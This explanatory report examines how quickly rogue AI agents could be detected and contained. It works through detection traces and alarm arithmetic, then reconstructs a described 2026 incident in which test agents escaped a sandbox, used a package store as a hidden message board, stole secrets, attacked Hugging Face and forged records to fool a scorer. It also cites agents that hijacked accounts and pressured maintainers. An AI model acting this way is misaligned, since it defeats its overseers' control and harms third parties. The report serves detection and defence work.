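# How quickly society could detect and counter a rogue AI system

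## What is a rogue AI system, and what does countering one involve?

A rogue AI system is one that pursues goals its developers and operators did not authorise and resists their attempts to correct it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, traces worry about such systems back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, lists Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among the founders of computing who raised the same concern. For most of that time, no machine could behave this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet during a cybersecurity test. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and parts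 of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Whether people could stop a more capable system that did something similar depends partly on how quickly they could notice it, agree on what they were seeing and act, compared with how quickly it could gain copies, money or access.

### Rogue systems, misuse and malfunction

An agent must meet both halves of the definition to count as rogue. One that takes a forbidden short cut but halts when an operator tells it to has misbehaved, but it has not gone rogue. The July agents are a borderline case. They acted without authorisation, and outside investigators found that some of them explored ways to conceal parts of their activity, according to a summary of the review in The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. But they seem to have been looking for a way to satisfy the test.

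The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". This definition classifies systems by the harm they could do, regardless of who intended it. A definition based on the system's relation to the people in charge of it is more useful for detection and response, because the first sign a defender sees may be as small as a stolen password or an unexplained bill for computing time.

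Human misuse differs from a system going rogue because a person supplies the harmful aim, and the system may do exactly as it is told. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates misuse from a system's own divergence from what people intended. Police can arrest a criminal, and governments can threaten a hostile state, but a rogue system would have other motives. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that it might be impossible to deter at all. Misuse can also produce a rogue system. Bengio's simplest route to a rogue AI is a person who builds one on purpose, and the system would not need its creator's continued attention to go on doing damage.

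Ordinary malfunction is harder to distinguish from rogue behavior. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) separates the two by intention, since a bug or a failure of ability does not involve a model pursuing goals contrary to its developer's. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, had a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. This was a serious mistake, but by their account the agent did not hide anything or resist anyone.

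"Intention" is an awkward word for software, and a definition of rogue AI can mostly do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant abilities by their observable effects, so deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whatever happens inside the system. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on military systems, leaves motive out entirely. Its test is whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain actions outside a system's authorised scope in the time available. This test suits an operator in the middle of an incident, who will rarely know at first whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intended). It is less useful for predicting what happens next, because an adversary, unlike a bug, adapts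 when someone tries to fix the problem.

### Loss of control

"Rogue" describes an AI system, while "loss of control" refers to a situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording also covers cases where a clear path exists but taking it would have terrible consequences. Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". In the first case, he thinks people need a response plan, which in the worst scenarios he considers would include shutting down power supplies. In the second, no response plan would help, so people need to prepare beforehand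 to prevent the situation from arising.

Other sources define loss of control inconsistently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase about a clear path. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a much lower threshold, which is met when humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, responds to this inconsistency with a scale. After reviewing 130 works and extracting 12 concrete scenarios, Apollo ranked outcomes by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control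 does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "loss of control" in its everyday sense when he says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events", citing the July incident as an example. That incident would most likely rank as a deviation on Apollo's scale, and it meets the 2026 definition only if one thinks regaining control was extremely costly.

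The 2026 definition could apply only if a system can undermine human control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems were not capable enough, because they could not sustain long autonomous operations or combine the necessary skills in the real world. The Report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer exercise control. Rogue systems fall under the active kind, although a system that its operator catches within an hour has gone rogue without causing a loss of control.

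### Agents, weights, compute and three situations

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. An agent combines that model with a program that can act on its output. The program gives the model a goal, carries out each command the model writes, such as opening a web page or running a script, and returns the result so the model can write the next command. The program may also keep a memory between steps and hold passwords, payment details or access to other services.

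The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. The hardware requirement is a real constraint, because running a leading model takes compute, meaning specialised processors and time on them, and most of those processors are in data centres whose owners charge for their use. An agent's controlling program, by contrast, can be small and run almost anywhere. It need not be in the same place as the model, so a rogue system's location can be ambiguous.

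Three situations follow, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

In the mildest case, an agent misbehaves on its developer's own machines. The developer owns the processors, can record every command and holds the off switch. The danger is that the agent gains control of the records or the switch. Russell complained that this had happened in July, with agents taking over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. An agent on a customer's machines poses a similar problem, but with weaker supervision. Bollinger and colleagues treat an agent that oversteps its limits inside an institution that legitimately deployed it as the nearer threat, because today's systems already have the abilities it requires. They add that staff review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful.

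An agent is harder to counter when it acts on outside systems while its model still runs at the developer. The developer can end the agent's activity by stopping the model, because every step of its reasoning passes through the developer's processors. But the evidence is split between the victim, who sees an intruder without knowing whose it is, and the developer, who sees an active agent without knowing what it has broken into. Stopping the model also doesn't remove what the agent planted or recover what it stole. Hugging Face was in this position. In a related case, the agent's controlling program runs on an outside computer and calls the model over the internet through a stolen account. Bollinger and colleagues expect such access to matter more than theft of weights as models do more of their work at the time of use. They think this also helps defenders, since the strongest models' reasoning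 has to pass through a small number of cloud providers.

The worst situation is when independent copies run on rented or stolen hardware. Either the weights have left the developer or the developer published them for anyone to download, so no single company can switch the system off. Defenders have to find every copy, because any they miss can start again. Outsiders can observe less as a system moves from a commercial cloud to hardware under its own control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of February 2026 models could not reliably complete steps such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies impose on new customers. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model given the opportunity copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

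### The response chain

Stopping a rogue system takes five steps. Someone has to detect that something is wrong and attribute it to a particular system or person. People with the authority to act then have to decide what to do, contain the system so that it can no longer spread or act, and eradicate it by removing every surviving copy or foothold.

Security teams already work in roughly this order against human intruders. Gruetzemacher matches his sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery to the cycle that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends for computer incidents. He distinguishes firmly between containment, in which a system may survive but can no longer operate freely, and eradication, in which defenders remove it. If defenders lift their restrictions before eradication is complete, the system can operate freely again, and an adversarial system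 may have left dormant copies on scattered devices in preparation for this. Eradication can therefore continue long after the emergency is over, and defenders may never be quite sure that they have finished.

The order of the earlier steps is less fixed. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports. It could stop first and investigate afterwards because it controlled the test. Shutting down another company's servers on a suspicion has far more serious consequences, so attribution and the decision will tend to come first in such cases.

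People can also make some decisions in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for failures with no adversary behind them. These are automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. For a system that works to defeat the response, he prefers escalation in planned stages, which leaves people with decisions to make during the incident.

Detection lag is the time from the first unauthorised act to the moment someone recognises it as unauthorised. Security firms call this dwell time when they write about intrusions. Total response time (L) is the detection lag plus the time it takes to attribute the act, decide on a response and contain the system. L excludes eradication because growth stops once the system is contained.

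### Lag and doubling time

Suppose that a rogue system starts with N copies and that the number doubles every T days. After T days there are 2N copies, after 2T days 4N, and after the whole response time L there are

N × 2^(L/T).

The exponent L/T is the number of doublings that fit into the response. Take a response of ten days, and a system that begins with ten copies:

| Doubling time T | Growth in 10 days | Ten copies become |
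|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1,000 times | about 10,000 |
| 1 week | about 2.7 times | about 27 |
| 1 month | about 1.3 times | about 13 |

The same ten-day lag is a catastrophe in the top row and a nuisance in the bottom row, so a lag can't be judged without knowing the growth rate. The benefit of shortening the lag also depends on the growth rate. If defenders cut their response time from ten days to five, they face about 320 copies instead of 10,000 when the doubling time is a day, and about 11 instead of 13 when it is a month.

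Rearranging the formula shows that if defenders could cope with at most M copies, they have T × log₂(M/N) days to contain the system. Growth from one copy to a thousand takes about ten doublings, which is ten days, ten weeks or ten months in the three cases.

The formula works equally well for counting infected machines, and roughly for money, as long as gains make further gains easier. But it assumes a constant doubling time, while every new copy of a large model needs hardware that someone has to rent or steal, and growth slows as the easily obtained hardware runs out. It also assumes that containment reaches all copies at once. It does not apply to a system that does not multiply, where a single copy with the right access could do the harm.

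The dispute over rogue AI is in large part about L and T. One side expects early attempts to be clumsy and visible, so that monitoring catches them and people repair the weakness before a more capable system comes along. The February evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* tends to support this view, since models that showed such behaviour in the laboratory typically failed in basic ways or gave themselves away. The other side expects a system to wait before acting openly, and people to notice it too late. The same Report also offers evidence for this view. It records that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested and that some have learned to obscure their plans for cheating on tests. On this view nobody can estimate L and T separately, because rapid copying attracts attention. A capable system might therefore grow slowly, or not at all, while it secured its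 position, and speed up only once containment had become difficult. Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. The first is encouraged that people caught those agents, while the second replies that a system nobody had caught would not appear in the record.

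## What traces would a rogue AI leave, and who could see them?

A rogue AI has to run on somebody's processors, send data over somebody's network and, unless it steals everything it needs, pay for both. These activities leave evidence, but most of the people who hold that evidence are not looking for a rogue AI.

Bollinger and colleagues tried to list the traces a rogue AI would leave. Over twelve weeks they interviewed 14 specialists in computer security, AI deployment and open-source intelligence (drawing conclusions from publicly available information). They identified 12 traces and rated each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Two scored high on both: transcripts that users post of an AI system disobeying or manipulating them, and outputs far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needed. The ratings are expert guesses, since the study had no confirmed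 rogue system to test them on. It came out in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident.

The traces fall into six layers:

| Trace | Who holds the data | Who looks at it now |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a model | The developer or cloud firm that runs the model | The provider's own staff, for misuse of its own models |
| Cloud bills and hardware orders | Cloud firms, chip sellers, the paying customer | Billing and fraud staff, for unpaid bills and stolen cards |
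| Network connections | Network operators and victims, with some data in public registries | Security teams, for intruders of any kind |
| Payments | Banks and payment firms, or a public ledger for cryptocurrency | Compliance staff, for financial crime |
| Odd outputs | The organisation using the system, and whoever receives its work | Reviewers, where there are any |
| Users' reports | The public | A few incident monitors |

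### Traffic to model providers

Bollinger and colleagues describe traffic to the few firms that run leading models for AI agents as the most reliable detection point now available. They call these firms the "inference chokepoint" (inference is running a trained model). The claim comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, who said that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen high-end processors and that some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations can offer that much hardware, so an agent has few providers to choose from.

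A model provider is much better placed than anyone else to spot a rogue agent. It can usually read the requests and the answers, knows which account sent them and can compare that account with others. An outsider, such as the security team of a company whose computer the agent is using, sees only that the machine contacts a model provider, how often, and how much data passes, because encryption hides the rest. Software developers produce the same kind of traffic all day, and Bollinger and colleagues concede that only unusual volume or timing would stand out. They rate the feasibility of this trace as medium. Another of their interviewees, a software engineer, thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by technical traces and would treat a suspicious agent like a human intruder. Providers can miss things too, since some let business customers switch off the logging of what they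 send and receive.

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives some idea of what an AI provider can see. The company, which develops the Claude models, detected suspicious activity in September 2025 and attributed it to a group it named GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work against about thirty organisations. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

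No single victim could have pieced that together. But people chose GTG-1002's targets and approved the important steps, and the campaign was noisy, at times sending several requests a second. A rogue agent working through a legitimate customer's account might leave a provider less evidence. The case also comes from the company's own account of a campaign it detected, which doesn't show how many others it missed.

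A developer can also hold the relevant data without examining it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a review of the summer's incidents by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reports that Anthropic went through its existing logs of 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, relaying The Guardian, reports that OpenAI employees had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour weeks before the July attack.

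### The problem of false alarms

Rogue accounts would be rare, so even a detector with low error rates could flag mostly innocent accounts. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, and rogue systems are using 100 of them. Its detector catches 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

- Rogue accounts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Innocent accounts flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
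- Share of alarms that are real (the detector's precision): 99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

About 99 in 100 flagged accounts will belong to innocent customers. At ten minutes an account, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, or a week's work for about 42 people. If the detector runs daily and flags different innocent customers each time, analysts will have about as many new accounts to check the next day. If there were only one rogue account instead of 100, about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Even with 100 rogue accounts, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, for half the alarms to be real.

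A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Running another detector of the same quality on only the flagged accounts would leave about 98 rogue and 10 innocent ones, a precision of roughly 90%. In practice, detectors tend to make the same mistakes. For example, almost any detector would flag a security firm running a large automated test for a client. One security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues, who had spent years on systems meant to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, said "we never really succeeded at that". Descriptions of known threats, written by people, had worked better, but nobody can write one for a kind of intruder that has barely appeared yet.

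The number of alarms a provider can act on also depends on the action it takes. It can read 10,000 accounts more closely, but it can hardly suspend 10,000 paying customers every day.

### Bills, connections and money

If a rogue system rents processors for its copies, the cloud firm has a customer name, payment details and a record of how heavily the machines are used. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent costs around $75 a day to run, assuming it pays a model provider's prices for 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. A charge that small would be unlikely to stand out. A thousand such agents would cost $75,000 a day, and whoever is paying would eventually notice the missing money if it wasn't the system's own. Bills are therefore better evidence of a system's spread than of its existence. If the system hijacks machines instead of renting them, their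 owner gets the bill.

Hardware orders are a coarser trace. Analysts can follow chip purchases through company announcements and watch data centres go up in commercial satellite images. They can learn from this who could run very large models, but they would not see a single agent on rented machines.

Network connections leave some public evidence, because anyone can search the registries that link internet names to machines and the logs of the certificates that websites use. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting unexpected connections or copying as highly valuable. They rate its feasibility as low for outsiders, but high if a regulator can obtain the companies' data.

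For now, the victim is often best placed to see the traces of a rogue AI. Hugging Face's intruder built a channel for its instructions out of public text-sharing and file-drop sites, and the company caught it largely with its own AI-based defences. IST points out that Hugging Face was unusual in having such defences, and that an organisation with weaker ones could have suffered more. Victims may also fail to recognise a rogue AI when they catch one. One practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing doesn't help them stop it. Another interviewee suggested that a rogue agent might reveal itself by repairing the flaw it had entered through, to keep others out. But criminals have done the same to keep rivals off machines they control, so a repaired flaw would not prove that the intruder was a rogue AI.

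Payments pass through institutions that are already legally required to look for suspicious ones, but their systems look for the habits of human criminals. Cryptocurrency ledgers are public, but they show transfers between accounts without showing who or what controls them. Evidence can also be scattered across companies. In one of Anthropic's incidents, each company involved could have seen only part of a Claude agent's attempt to publish a software package. The agent needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for the number, then found a free email service.

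### Odd outputs

Bollinger and colleagues asked three of their interviewees how an autonomous system's behaviour might differ from that of a person using AI. All three distrusted timing as a signal, because although activity around the clock or at machine speed may expose a crude system, a capable one could keep to a human pace. They considered the system's output more reliable evidence. A person falsifying a financial record changes a few numbers, while an autonomous system might rewrite the entire database. An attack of state-level quality on a trivial target would be another warning sign.

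The organisation that uses the agent holds this evidence, and somebody there has to read it. In one experiment that Bollinger and colleagues cite, researchers had an agent build and publish an iPhone app. The agent invented a phone number instead of asking for the real one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs afterwards. Excessive thoroughness may also be a poor sign of anything worse, because ordinary coding agents often do more than anyone asked.

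### Why private hardware is so much harder

A cloud firm can see who is renting its machines, but normally not what a model on them is working on. Privately owned machines have no cloud provider and no cloud bill. The computer may hold detailed records of every file and program the agent touched, but only its owner can read them. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that the traces visible from outside are "close to zero". Outsiders can see only ordinary-looking internet traffic and whatever the system does to other people, so the first report may well come from a victim.

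The cost of hardware somewhat reassured their interviewees. The software engineer said that models that run on a consumer machine reason poorly, and that rising prices are pushing serious work towards the big providers. But a rogue system could be good enough for its purpose without matching the best model, and anyone with a modest server can run downloadable models that are much more capable than those a laptop can run. Some of these models have also had their safeguards removed. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 altered models on Hugging Face, which together had 43.1 million downloads. The altered versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

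### What users report

The Loss of Control Observatory is the closest thing to public monitoring of all these traces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains how it works. The researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, used words associated with shock or with scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended), and included an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 such posts for the five months to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each of these out of 9. A score of 5 meant there was clear evidence of misbehaviour and a mundane explanation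 fitted less well. The 895 posts that scored 5 or higher came to 698 incidents after duplicates were merged.

Most of the 698 cases were minor, with 516 getting the lowest qualifying score, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9. In the case that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. When the volunteer in charge refused it, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. In another case, which comes closer to going rogue in the full sense, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting.

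The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9 times, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7 times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that agents may have behaved worse, more people may have been using them, or users may have become better at documenting what they saw. To check Claude's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a check on 52 posts could not rule out an error rate of 0.2%, and if Claude had wrongly promoted that share of the 183,420 posts, the errors would account for about 370 of the 895.

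The Observatory has since counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 for the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record, but the July count may not be much higher than the 319 incidents recorded in the 32 days to 12 March. If the counting method has stayed the same, the count must have fallen during the spring before nearly doubling in July.

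An incident enters this count only if a user notices it, thinks it worth mentioning and posts it on X, so successful deception never appears. Most of the users who post are software developers. Some entries rest on a chatbot "admitting" what it did when its user confronted it, which is weak evidence because chatbots readily produce plausible confessions. The count would also miss an independent copy running on a stolen server, because it would have no user to report it.

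Other public monitors are slower. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that software could pick up a post within minutes, while databases built on news stories take days to months and the EU's legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in another monitor, is dated 29 August and repeats the Observatory's July figures. When CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, covered the summer's break-ins in a briefing, it relayed what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. Bollinger and colleagues want far more of this public monitoring but acknowledge that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

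### Turning reports into a warning

Someone also has to judge how serious a set of incidents is. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list warning signs in advance and watch for them. It lists seven: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. IST calls these "indicators" while they are theoretical and "indications" once someone has documented a case. The evidence determines the warning level. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 means consistent patterns across different deployments. At Level 4, incidents are widespread, with several indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means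 of control have failed and corrections no longer work.

In August 2026, IST rated the summer's incidents at Level 2 and noted that none of the tests involved had real-time monitoring. It worried most about a case reported by the AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer saw through the attempt and refused. IST found three of its seven indicators in that one case, which is part of its description of Level 4, although the incidents were not widespread and the AI Security Institute knew of no resulting harm. The Observatory's hundreds of reports, from many products and users, could arguably support Level 3. A government that adopted the scale would therefore reach a different level depending on which evidence it counted.

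## How long did it take to notice the AI incidents of 2026?

In the 2026 incidents with known dates, it took between two days and nearly four months for anyone to recognise that an AI agent had broken into a real system. Stopping the agents after that usually took hours. The people who were slowest to notice often already had the evidence, either in unread records or in alerts they had judged harmless.

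### What OpenAI saw before the attack

The fullest timeline is in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI trained and tested the agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents could reach only a few services, including Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had set up so that they could install software without going online. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. At 18:24 UTC on 26 May, agents gained indirect access to the internet by getting Artifactory to fetch material for them.

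An internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened, including the message board and the forbidden internet access. But the agents kept using Artifactory in these ways for another month. On 26 June they exploited a flaw in it to make themselves administrators. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to find a way in. Responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must attack flawed software. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

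The responders had an accurate description of what the agents were doing but did not treat it as an emergency. The test may have misled them, because people who run a hacking test expect it to set off hacking alarms.

The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised account, took the system offline and cancelled the agents' passwords. They put a repaired version online at 01:16 on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the repaired version went online, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board, with messages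 written as folder names.

### How OpenAI learned that the attack was its own

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests connected with Artifactory accounts. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders discovered that connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords, it learned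 that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them.

This was partly luck. OpenAI says the activity that triggered the alert of 19 July had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the alert would not have sounded if the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone. But Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

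How long OpenAI took to notice depends on where the count starts. Up to the alert of 19 July, the lag was

- 54 days from the first access to outside systems on 26 May,
- 11.5 days from the renewed access on 8 July, and
- 8.3 days from 04:38 on 11 July, when Hugging Face's servers first gave up internal secrets.

The 54-day figure measures how long agents went beyond their limits before anyone understood the scale of the problem. The 11.5-day figure is a fairer measure of the July attack alone, since OpenAI had closed the earlier route on 5 and 6 July. Somebody at OpenAI saw the warning signs at about 26 May without recognising what they meant, so the lag from that date would be close to zero if seeing the activity counted as detection. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

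### What happened after the alert

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That was fairly quick for a Sunday and for an alert whose cause nobody yet understood. But much of the worst damage inside OpenAI's infrastructure happened during those hours. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored its passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. An agent that wanted to hide its actions from its overseers could have tried to use those credentials. At 15:59, agents took full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved one of the assigned problems in the intended way.

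Removing what the agents had left behind took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for their messages. By 23 July, staff reported that everything running on the family of experimental models behind the attack had been shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running at a low level and shut it down. Finding that version took nine days from the attribution, even though OpenAI owned the hardware and there is no sign that any person or AI was trying to hide it.

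OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors the reasoning models write out as they work. It claims this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident for weeks, and it is easier to show that a monitor would catch a known case than an unknown one. An earlier alert would also have had to lead to a better decision than the one on 27 June, when staff responded but let the run continue. OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond, but that would not have helped on 27 June because staff did respond. Its new rules on which behaviours must be escalated and who can order a halt more directly address how staff decide whether to stop a run.

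### What Hugging Face's alerts showed

Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI, though still too slow to keep the agents out of its internal systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, including their preparations on an outside machine. By OpenAI's timeline, they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last recorded action. They took less than 13 of those hours to go from running commands on a single machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

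Hugging Face's security software raised alerts during the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an Italian technology firm's summary of Hugging Face's findings, reports that several layers of the defences produced signals but nobody raised their priority, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) sounds more favourable, reporting that an AI-based system for sorting real warnings from routine noise connected the signals and flagged the break-in.

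Both accounts could be true if the system made the connection but gave it too low a priority to wake anyone. The attack began in earnest on a Saturday, and about two-thirds of the actions in noze's daily count took place that weekend. The last action came on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. That Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It also said it had changed its alerting so that serious alerts now reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. Most likely, people acted on Monday on warnings that had been building up since Saturday. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so the 58 hours can't be divided into time spent noticing the attack and time spent stopping it. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, and people there responded to all three, so weekend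 staffing can't explain OpenAI's longer delay.

Something besides Hugging Face's response may have helped end the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, a day before the company cut them off, and outside investigators could not establish why.

Investigators worked out what had happened faster than they could have a few years earlier. Hugging Face says AI tools did in hours an analysis that would usually take days, although the company had to use a downloadable model after commercial ones refused to process the attack data. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators recovered the rest after working out the key. During its response, the company also retrieved some of the agents' own logs, which a more careful intruder might not have left on the outside machine.

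### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the board's first message. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

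OpenAI had launched the agents for the test, tens of thousands of them, and they had not multiplied by themselves. Some found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and most of those were working on problems that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and that these accounted for 93% of the problems discussed on the board.

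Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents had worked out within hours how the test generated its answers and could already produce them. In their account, the agents thought the automated scorer might read their records and reject an answer they had not earned, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. This explanation deserves more weight because Wijk and colleagues had read the agents' own reasoning, which Hugging Face could not do when it first drew its conclusion.

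The motive matters for detection because it determined whom the agents tried to deceive. Their target was the scorer, which, as far as the investigators understood, was not making the check they were guarding against. The agents did extensive research on falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one successful forgery, though all the forgeries were small. OpenAI says it saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. That may be right, but the ability to forge records for a scorer would also be useful against a security team.

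The investigation covered only part of July and relied heavily on AI tools to read transcripts too long for people to get through. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation also did not examine OpenAI's response, so the information about when OpenAI's staff noticed things and what they decided comes from the company's own account.

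### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

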